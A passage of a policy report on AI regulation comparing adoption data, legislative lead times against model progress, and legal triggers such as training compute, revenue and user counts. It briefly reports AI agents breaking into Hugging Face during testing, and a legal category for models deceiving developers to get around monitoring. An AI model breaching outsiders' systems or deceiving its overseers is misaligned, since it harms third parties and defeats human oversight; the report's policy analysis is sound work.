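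The data could also help time reviews of the law. Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI six months ahead. In the winter supplement they expected it to reach 22%, and by July 2026 it was between 21% and 22%. If a similar question showed that many more lenders planned to use AI for credit decisions, a regulator would have about six months to prepare, which is enough time to issue guidance or train inspectors but not to write a new statute.

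Starting a review automatically when adoption reaches a fixed percentage would be risky. A law requiring a review once 15% of firms used AI would have triggered one in November 2025 simply because the Bureau changed its question. To prevent this, the legislature would have to keep the question's wording fixed or require the Bureau to ask the old and new questions together for a time.

Official statistics can also arrive late. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released answers about AI that it had collected from about 30,000 households the previous June (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). Official figures may also become less detailed. A 2026 Commerce Department order restricts the Bureau to two of the oldest methods of protecting respondents' privacy, according to APDU (2026), an association of people who use public data. The order bans adding random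 "noise" to published figures (The Census Project, *Standard Deviations*, 2026). Without noise to disguise small groups, the Bureau may have to leave some of them out, such as the hospitals in one small state.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

A law could require companies to report the adoption data they now volunteer. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) assessed ten major developers and found that none disclosed how many people its main model affected or in which sectors. Some have since become more open, but voluntary reports differ in their definitions, dates and coverage. A legal requirement could set common definitions and let an auditor check the classifiers.

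There are partial precedents. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish their number of monthly EU users every six months. American federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI, and the EU's AI Act will require public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems. A register names the organisation and the purpose, so it is more useful than usage totals for finding AI in consequential tasks. These lists would still leave out most private hospitals, banks and employers.

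Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled. The figure for unfilled posts would be valuable because many of Anthropic's customers had simply hired less. But companies would have to say why they made each decision, and they may not know or may prefer to give another explanation. Since 2025 New York has asked firms announcing mass layoffs whether automation contributed, and early press reports found that none had said yes. Governments would probably learn more by linking data on AI use to payroll records, as the Danish researchers did, because that doesn't rely on companies to admit that AI affected their decisions.

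Incident reports are hard to interpret without usage data. Fifty wrongful refusals by a benefits system would be alarming if it had made 1,000 decisions, but much less so if it had made a million. Similarly, a company with no reported incidents may have a safe product or hardly any customers. Collecting incident reports and usage data from the same companies at the same time would therefore help.

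Reporting usage data poses risks to both customers and companies. To report on sensitive uses, a company has to analyse more of its customers' private conversations, and the resulting records could leak or be sought by the police. Detailed figures could also reveal a firm's plans or clients to competitors. A regulator could receive them in confidence and publish only totals, as statistical agencies do, but confidentiality limits enforcement. American law generally prevents the Census Bureau from passing a firm's answers to regulators, so it can report that a quarter of firms use AI, but not which ones. If it did identify them, fewer firms would answer honestly.

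The paperwork from mandatory reporting would burden small firms most, and 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. It seems more sensible to require reports only from the largest AI providers and from organisations that use AI for a short list of decisions, such as credit, hiring, benefits and medical treatment. Everyone else could continue to answer voluntary surveys. Providers can't report on open-weight models that other people run, so the organisations using those models would have to.

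### Harms that usage data cannot foresee

Better reporting would still give no warning of harms that need few users. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no customers, and one person planning a biological attack would make almost no difference to a count of a billion weekly users. Regulators would also miss harm among a product's heaviest users unless companies reported hours of use as well as the number of users.

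Nor do usage totals show how many organisations depend on the same model. The Census question, for instance, doesn't ask for the supplier's name.

A product can also change after people adopt it, as ChatGPT did when it gained agents that make purchases. If a clinic's note-taking assistant began ordering tests by itself, the clinic would still count as one user of AI.

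## How do legislative lead times compare with the pace of new models?

Good data on AI use helps a regulator only if the law lets the regulator act on it, and legislatures take time to pass laws. A rule's lead time runs from its first formal proposal to the day companies must comply and officials can enforce it. Lead times for the main laws on frontier models and high-risk systems have ranged from about one year to more than seven. Over the past few years, a new model has typically overtaken the previous leader about every seven weeks.

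### The laws so far

| Law | First proposal | Adoption | First duties | All main duties in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026, when officials gained powers to enforce them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | None |
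| Colorado's AI Act | April 2024 | May 2024 | Due February 2026, then June 2026 | Never, as a new law replaced it in May 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Draft June 2026, bill July 2026 | Not adopted by early December 2026 | None | None |

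The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added duties for their developers in June 2023, and the final act kept a version of them. The lead time for these duties was 63 months from the Commission's proposal, or 38 months from Parliament's amendments.

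The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. The rules will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from December 2027, and to AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The amendment took eight months, so the EU can change an AI law fairly quickly, at least when it is postponing rules.

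Colorado never enforced its 2024 act. Legislators postponed it once, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original, but the state replaced it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

California's legislative lead time depends heavily on the starting date. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and added its main transparency duties that July, and those duties became binding less than six months later. But SB 53 built on SB 1047, which he had introduced in February 2024. Counted from that bill, California took 23 months to bring a frontier law into force.

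### When did Illinois start?

The lead time for Illinois's AI law depends on which of three starting dates is used. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, dates SB 315 to 24 January 2025, when the bill made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans. In May 2026, senators replaced the bill's text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act through the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*. An AI bill with the same title and sponsor, SB 3312, had been in the Senate since 3 February 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026).

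The new text then passed quickly, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate on 21 May and 110 to 0 in the House on 27 May, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until 1 January 2028.

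The audits will begin 35 months after the loan bill, 23 months after the first AI bill, and 18 months after the governor's signature. The best measure of lead time is 23 months, because the loan bill is irrelevant to AI and the 18-month figure covers only the phase-in between adopting a rule and applying it.

### Congress in December 2026

When Pritzker signed the act, he said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The closest attempt began on 4 June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July,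 but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a rewritten version on 19 November, but the full text had still not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Politico, as cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

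Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that legislation must still survive a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

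Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several areas where both parties want legislation, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress passed a frontier law in mid-2027 with the same 18-month phase-in as Illinois, the main duties would begin around the end of 2028, about two and a half years after the first draft.

### How fast the frontier moved

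Epoch AI counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead will change about 11 times between the governor's signing of the act and Illinois's first audits. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the filing of SB 3312 in February 2026 and the start of December.

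A count of leaders doesn't show how much better each one was. The most widely used measure of that is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by estimating how long it would take a human expert. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%.

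| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Stage of the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | EU still negotiating the AI Act |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | SB 53 one month old |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | SB 53 signed but not in force |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | SB 3312 filed in Illinois |
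| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | SB 3312 in committee |

Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles depend on the period measured. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months, although the institute measured the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for comparison, and the figure for recent models is probably near the lower end.

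METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current test tasks are that long. Claude Mythos Preview's figure is therefore a minimum, and nobody can tell from it whether growth has since sped up or slowed down. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. The first four figures in the table predate that correction.

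### The growth formula

If a lead time is L months and the horizon doubles every d months, there are L/d doublings during the lead time, and each one multiplies the horizon by two:

growth = 2^(L/d)

Illinois's phase-in is 18 months. Over that period, the horizon would grow about 6-fold if it doubled every seven months, about 23-fold if it doubled every four months, and about 70-fold if it kept doubling every 89 days. The doubling time therefore affects this growth more than a few months of extra delay would.

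| Period | Months | Growth if d = 4 months | Growth if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, bill to duties | 12 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| Illinois, signature to audits | 18 | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| RAISE Act, bill to duties | 22 | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| Illinois, first AI bill to audits | 23 | 54-fold | 10-fold |
| Proposed limit on state rules | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

The last row comes from the June draft of the federal package, which would have barred states from regulating how developers build models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator with his own frontier bill, objected at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". On these figures, he has a point, because the ban would have lasted longer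 than any state in the table took to write and phase in a law.

During nine months of SB 53's lead time, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon grew about 5.3-fold. The formula gives 4.8-fold for a four-month doubling time and 2.4-fold for seven months. Even if METR's correction took the full 20% off the later model's horizon, growth would be about 4.3-fold, still much closer to the four-month figure. This comparison covers only two models over a short period, but it suggests that the four-month doubling time was the better guide during 2025.

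The formula is much less useful over long periods. Over the 79 months between the Commission's proposal and the EU's first high-risk duties, it gives about 2,500-fold growth with a seven-month doubling time and nearly 900,000-fold with a four-month one. Neither is a sensible estimate, because the doubling time changed during that period and could change again before December 2027.

For Illinois, the formula can give a rough idea of what auditors might face. Starting from Mythos Preview's minimum of 16 hours, 6-fold growth would produce a model that can do tasks of a little over two 40-hour weeks, and 23-fold growth would produce one that can do tasks of about nine. The two models would be very different to audit, but METR's current tests couldn't distinguish between them.

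### New releases and new risks

A 23-fold longer horizon doesn't mean a 23-fold larger risk. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that finishes half of them isn't necessarily reliable enough to run an attack or a business. Some dangers may depend on a particular skill that appears suddenly, while others, such as a bank's reliance on one supplier, hardly depend on the horizon.

Most changes in which model leads probably don't call for a new rule either. Models had been replacing one another for years before one completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack in April 2026. For a regulator concerned with hacking, that result mattered more than the previous several releases combined, but a count of releases would treat them all alike.

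Toner's adaptation buffer is a better comparison with the phase-in. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by about four to seven months, they will match the best closed models of July 2026 about a year before Illinois's first audit. The audits could still catch dangers in the models of 2028, but they would come too late to help contain the abilities that models already had when the governor signed the act.

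Legislators have more time to address harms that depend on integration. If a hospital spends four years adopting a diagnostic tool, a law that takes 23 months from bill to full effect can be in place before the tool is in routine use. The EU's seven-year wait for its last high-risk rules is longer than even that adoption period.

### Phase-ins are a choice

Legislators decide how much time passes between signing a law and applying it. In Illinois, they moved the main duties from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill, according to Schweikert. With the earlier date, the gap would have been about six months and the growth over that period 2- to 3-fold. The extra year accounts for most of the 23-fold figure.

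The delay gives developers time to build compliance programmes and decide how to combine them with those for California and New York, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Independent audits of frontier developers are also new, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An extra year might help such standards develop. But the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the audits.

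Other provisions suggest that developers don't need 18 months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives a company only 90 days before the audit requirement applies if it first meets the law's definition of a large frontier developer after the audits begin. Even if the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow less than 2-fold in that period. California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect three months after the governor signed it. The largest companies will therefore have been following similar rules for two years by the time Illinois's framework duty begins.

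Phase-ins can be much shorter still. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. Agencies often miss such deadlines, but the bill's sponsors evidently don't think a long wait is unavoidable.

### General rules can outlast particular models

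A law can cover new frontier models without being rewritten for each one. Illinois requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, explain how it will respond to them, review this framework at least once a year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The same duties will apply to a model released in 2029 as to one released in 2027, without a new vote. California's law has applied in the same way to every frontier model released by large developers since January 2026.

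Once in force, such a law can also work quickly. Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The two years of lead time occur only once, and after that the state should learn of a serious incident within days, if the developer notices it.

This flexibility has a drawback, because a general rule lets companies decide much of what it requires. A developer that sets a high threshold for danger could follow its own framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The act provides for some correction through a yearly report, which the state's emergency management agency will publish from 2029. The report can recommend changes to the law, but the legislature would have to pass them.

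General wording also fails when a new kind of product doesn't fit the law's categories. In 2022, millions of people began using a general-purpose chatbot that didn't fit well into the EU's proposed act, with its list of uses. The EU needed a new chapter because people had started using a different kind of AI, and another year of steady improvement in older systems would not have created that need. Something similar may be happening to the FRONTIER Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the rewritten version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Four months after introducing the bill, one of its two lead sponsors had found a gap in it, although the change of majority in Congress is another likely reason for the rewrite.

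### Delays that have little to do with AI

Some of the longest delays came from politics and procedure. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits of the largest developers from January 2026, two years earlier than Illinois. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the grounds that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, not because the technology had overtaken it. In effect, he faulted the bill for following the frontier and ignoring deployment. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he expanded SB 53 the next summer. The delay produced a law that the governor would sign, but it didn't include the audits.

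New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. In Washington, splitting one package among several committees took up part of the summer, and the November election then changed who would decide. These obstacles would have existed even if AI models had been improving more slowly. They would also delay a law about the use of AI in hospitals, which is a reason for legislatures not to wait until adoption reaches a worrying level.

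Faster lawmaking risks leaving gaps. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in a test of an unreleased model, because it covers systems that companies offer to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing.

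## What triggers can tie a law to the frontier or to diffusion?

The gap in the Kill Switch Act comes from its trigger, the measurable condition that brings a company or system under a rule. AI laws and proposals rely on five main kinds of trigger: the computation used to train a model, the model's tested abilities, the size of its developer, the number of its users, and the purpose people use it for. Triggers based on computation or ability follow the capability frontier, and those based on users or purpose follow diffusion. Developer size can follow either, depending on whether it is measured by research budget or sales.

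### Training computation

The EU AI Act gives extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10^26. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that California's law, SB 53, covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, so a company can come under it before the model is finished.

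A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, so this trigger can apply before there is a model to test. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why the amount of computation was also once a good guide to a model's ability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's errors fall at a fairly predictable rate as developers add data and computation. Officials could therefore estimate how capable the next model would be, and only a few rich companies could afford to build it.

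Caputo criticizes most frontier laws for assuming that progress will keep coming from ever larger pretraining runs. He cites reports that several leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, possibly because good training text was running short. Companies then found other ways to improve their models, such as having them reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers once spent about 1% of a model's training computation after pretraining, but that by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10% to 20%. The computation a model uses to reason about each question doesn't count as training.

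Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further. A legal threshold set between the two amounts of computation would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its more capable successor.

One pair of models doesn't make the measure useless. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, and its estimate for Grok 4 suggests xAI was still building very large models that summer. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass today's thresholds. The thresholds will then cover too many models, and regulators with few experts will have little time for each. Sexton reports that at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold by June 2025, and that Epoch projects 357 by 2030.

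A company can also stay under a threshold by choosing which computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs that staff restarted, or the computation another model used to write training data. In the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the EU counts pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning before deployment. California also counts later fine-tuning. It is less clear how to treat a small model whose design was found using a larger, regulated one. A developer could also train a small model on a big one's answers, as described earlier. New York's legislature tried to close that route in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million.

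### Tested capability

The EU's law uses computation only as a shortcut for its underlying test, which is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". This is judged with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these are capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The definition therefore moves with the frontier without amendment, but it stops covering a dangerous ability once better models appear.

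The tests also become outdated, as METR's tasks and the AI Security Institute's first simulated attack did. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to investigate or disclose it. The public relies on developers for most of this information, so the law could leave everyone knowing less.

Sexton still prefers definitions based on capability, with federal experts adjusting them. The incentive problem is smaller if a different trigger determines who must run the tests and the results determine only what happens next. State laws on frontier models work roughly this way. The amount of computation determines which developers are covered, and the largest developers must then set their own capability thresholds.

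### The size of the company

California's strictest duties depend on a $500 million revenue test as well as on computation, and Wilson Sonsini reports that most of Illinois's requirements likewise apply only to large developers that have passed 10^26 operations. A revenue test exempts startups, but it measures sales, so a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing on the market could have the most capable model in the world and still not count as large.

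Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is based on spending, so it would cover that laboratory. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration.

Their case rests on a comparison between banks and drug companies. A drug company's conduct after it ships a pill usually can't make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each product. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so American law mostly regulates the bank. They think an AI developer is more like the bank, because attackers keep finding new ways past a model's safeguards, and a faulty model can pass its faults on to other models if the developer uses it to train them or to watch for intruders.

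Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. A law that requires a report with each new model has to specify whether a small update counts as one. Under a company-based law, the developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and separately before big decisions.

A company could split its research among several subsidiaries to avoid a trigger. But courts and regulators have long experience treating related firms as one, and there are so few frontier developers that one trying this would be easy to spot. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) already counts affiliates, which it defines by common control.

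Proliferation is a more serious objection. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, a law covering a few rich companies would miss many dangerous developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer. They suggest spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient, and argue that the richest developers would still need rules of their own.

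Their proposal fits accidents inside a developer particularly well. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, but a spending trigger would have covered OpenAI whatever the model's size. It would also have covered OpenAI throughout the change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Companies' budgets change too, but legislators can follow them more easily than training methods.

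### The number of users

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under this law. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that it was the first AI chatbot designated and that OpenAI had four months to comply. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

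ChatGPT's search feature passed the user threshold long before the Commission designated it. OpenAI reported 41.3 million users for the six months to March 2025, just under the limit, and 120.4 million in October 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that the difficulty was whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing links is legally a "search engine". The Commission took ten more months to decide that it was. More than a year will have passed between OpenAI's October report and its deadline, mostly because the legal definition was written for older products.

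The designations also rest on companies' own user counts, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A company might be tempted to count narrowly, for example by reporting users of one feature instead of the whole product. The threshold would also miss a companion app with five million devoted teenage users.

Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the Commission should also consider a model's number of registered end users, among other criteria, when it decides on its own to designate the model as a systemic risk. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a mediocre model because a large part of the economy relies on it. This is the closest the Act comes to a trigger for the shared dependence that worries financial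 regulators, although registered users may not use the model heavily.

Officials have to choose to use this power. In February 2026, an internal Commission note put work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to set aside that year, according to press reports summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### The type of use

The AI Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples. The trigger is putting AI to a listed use, so a bank that scores borrowers with AI will come under the rules regardless of how old its model is or how many other banks do the same.

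A list of uses goes out of date when people find a new one. Companionship isn't on the list, although companion chatbots have prompted several American laws. Firms can also describe a use in a way that avoids the list. The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and the provider is the first to assess whether its system qualifies. A recruiter could claim that its software only sorts applications, even if nobody reads the ones at the bottom. The Act limits this by always treating a listed system as high-risk if it profiles individuals.

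A broad definition can cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI with a material effect on access to jobs and to services such as insurance. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. They also argue that users can't be expected to detect deception that arose in a model's training. Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to leave credit scoring to a law about frontier developers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't oppose all rules on use.

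### Three models, one set of triggers

Consider three imaginary models:

- **An unreleased model.** Its developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it and has $5 billion in revenue and a $4 billion research budget. It is as capable as any model in the world. Staff in California and Dublin use it to write code, and nobody outside the company has access.
- **A small open-weight model.** Training took 6 × 10^24 operations. It matches the best closed models of six months ago, and anyone can download it. Its developer has $200 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on research.
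- **An old model.** It dates from 2023 and took 5 × 10^24 operations. Each month 50 million people in the EU use it through a search assistant. Its owner has $2 billion in revenue, spends $300 million a year on AI research, and has never trained anything larger.

| Trigger | Unreleased model | Open-weight model | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Yes, at least if staff in the EU use it | No | No |
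| EU AI Act: matches the most advanced models | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not | No |
| SB 53: more than 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion in research spending | Yes | No | No |
| Digital Services Act: 45 million monthly EU users | No | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act: high-risk list | No | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use |
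| EU AI Act: designation by the Commission | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The unreleased model meets every frontier trigger. California's law applies because the safety framework it requires must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Whether EU law applies is less clear, because its duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that building a model into the company's own system and putting that system into service can count as placing it on the market. It makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but not if the model poses systemic risk. If only the Californian staff used the model, the EU's claim to regulate it would be much weaker.

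The old model meets only the user trigger, and only because its product is a search engine. If the same 50 million people were customers of banks that used the model in their internal systems, the Digital Services Act would not apply. The high-risk list could cover the banks, but systems already in service when the rules start in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. The exemption saves firms from rebuilding working software, but it favours the old systems that organisations have come to depend on.

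None of the automatic triggers on models or companies covers the open-weight model, even though a criminal would probably choose it. The European Commission could designate it, and says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But a designation after release would place duties on a developer that can no longer recall the copies.

A trigger tied to a fixed ability would cover both the unreleased model and the open-weight one. For example, a law could apply to any model that can finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack. Unlike a threshold that rises with the frontier, this trigger would still cover that ability as it spread, but it would be open to Toner's objection that enforcement gets more intrusive every year. The trigger might still make sense as a temporary measure to lengthen the adaptation buffer.

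### What a trigger sets in motion

Once a law applies, the main duties are to publish plans, report incidents and, in some places, undergo audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that all frontier developers in California, not only the largest, must publish a report on their models, including their intended uses and restrictions.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Regular independent audit |
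|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | No, though the code expects outside evaluators in many cases |
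| Digital Services Act, largest services | No general deadline | Every year |

The definition of an incident is also a trigger. California counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a similar event might be reportable only under the deception rule, and a dispute over whether that rule applies could outlast the 15-day reporting deadline. A definition that included any unauthorised access to an outsider's systems would be simpler and would have covered every case that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed.

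Illinois's audits check whether a developer complies with the act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes rules on what auditors may see, how they report, and what the company must publish. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws amount to a national standard in practice because a company will operate the same models nationwide.

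OpenAI will probably be audited for ChatGPT's user numbers under the Digital Services Act before it is audited for its computing power in Illinois. The Act requires a yearly audit of designated services, so the first is likely in 2027, a year ahead of Illinois. It will cover how OpenAI handles risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, while the computing trigger leads to questions such as whether an unreleased model can attack a power grid.

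### Changing a trigger without a new law

A delegated act lets the European Commission itself change certain details of a law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to use delegated acts to amend the computing threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is much faster than passing the AI Act, which took years.

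The Commission has been slow to use the power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by July 2025 France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission's internal note of February 2026 made a review a priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that it still hadn't committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July kept the figure at 10^25. Being able to change the threshold quickly doesn't help much if officials can't agree on a new number. Agreement is difficult because, as the GPT-5 case shows, a higher threshold would remove many unremarkable models but might also remove some of the best.

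The EU can correct individual mistakes without moving the threshold. A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities don't pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. This second correction will work less well, because officials have to notice a small, dangerous model before they can designate it, while developers have a strong incentive to contest the presumption. Sexton notes that California and New York have no explicit power to designate models below the threshold.

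Yearly reviews are weaker triggers. The European Commission (2025) says it must check each year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing, and it can amend the list itself. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the state's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

A law can also refer to outside standards. California requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, so new technical guidance can influence their practice without a new vote by legislators. This works only if the standards are ready in time, as the EU's delay to its high-risk rules showed.

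Some triggers need no decision about technology. The Digital Services Act ties its 45-million-user threshold to the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5%. This works because the threshold represents a share of the public. A computing threshold could also be a fixed fraction of the largest known training run, but as it rose, it would stop covering older dangerous models.

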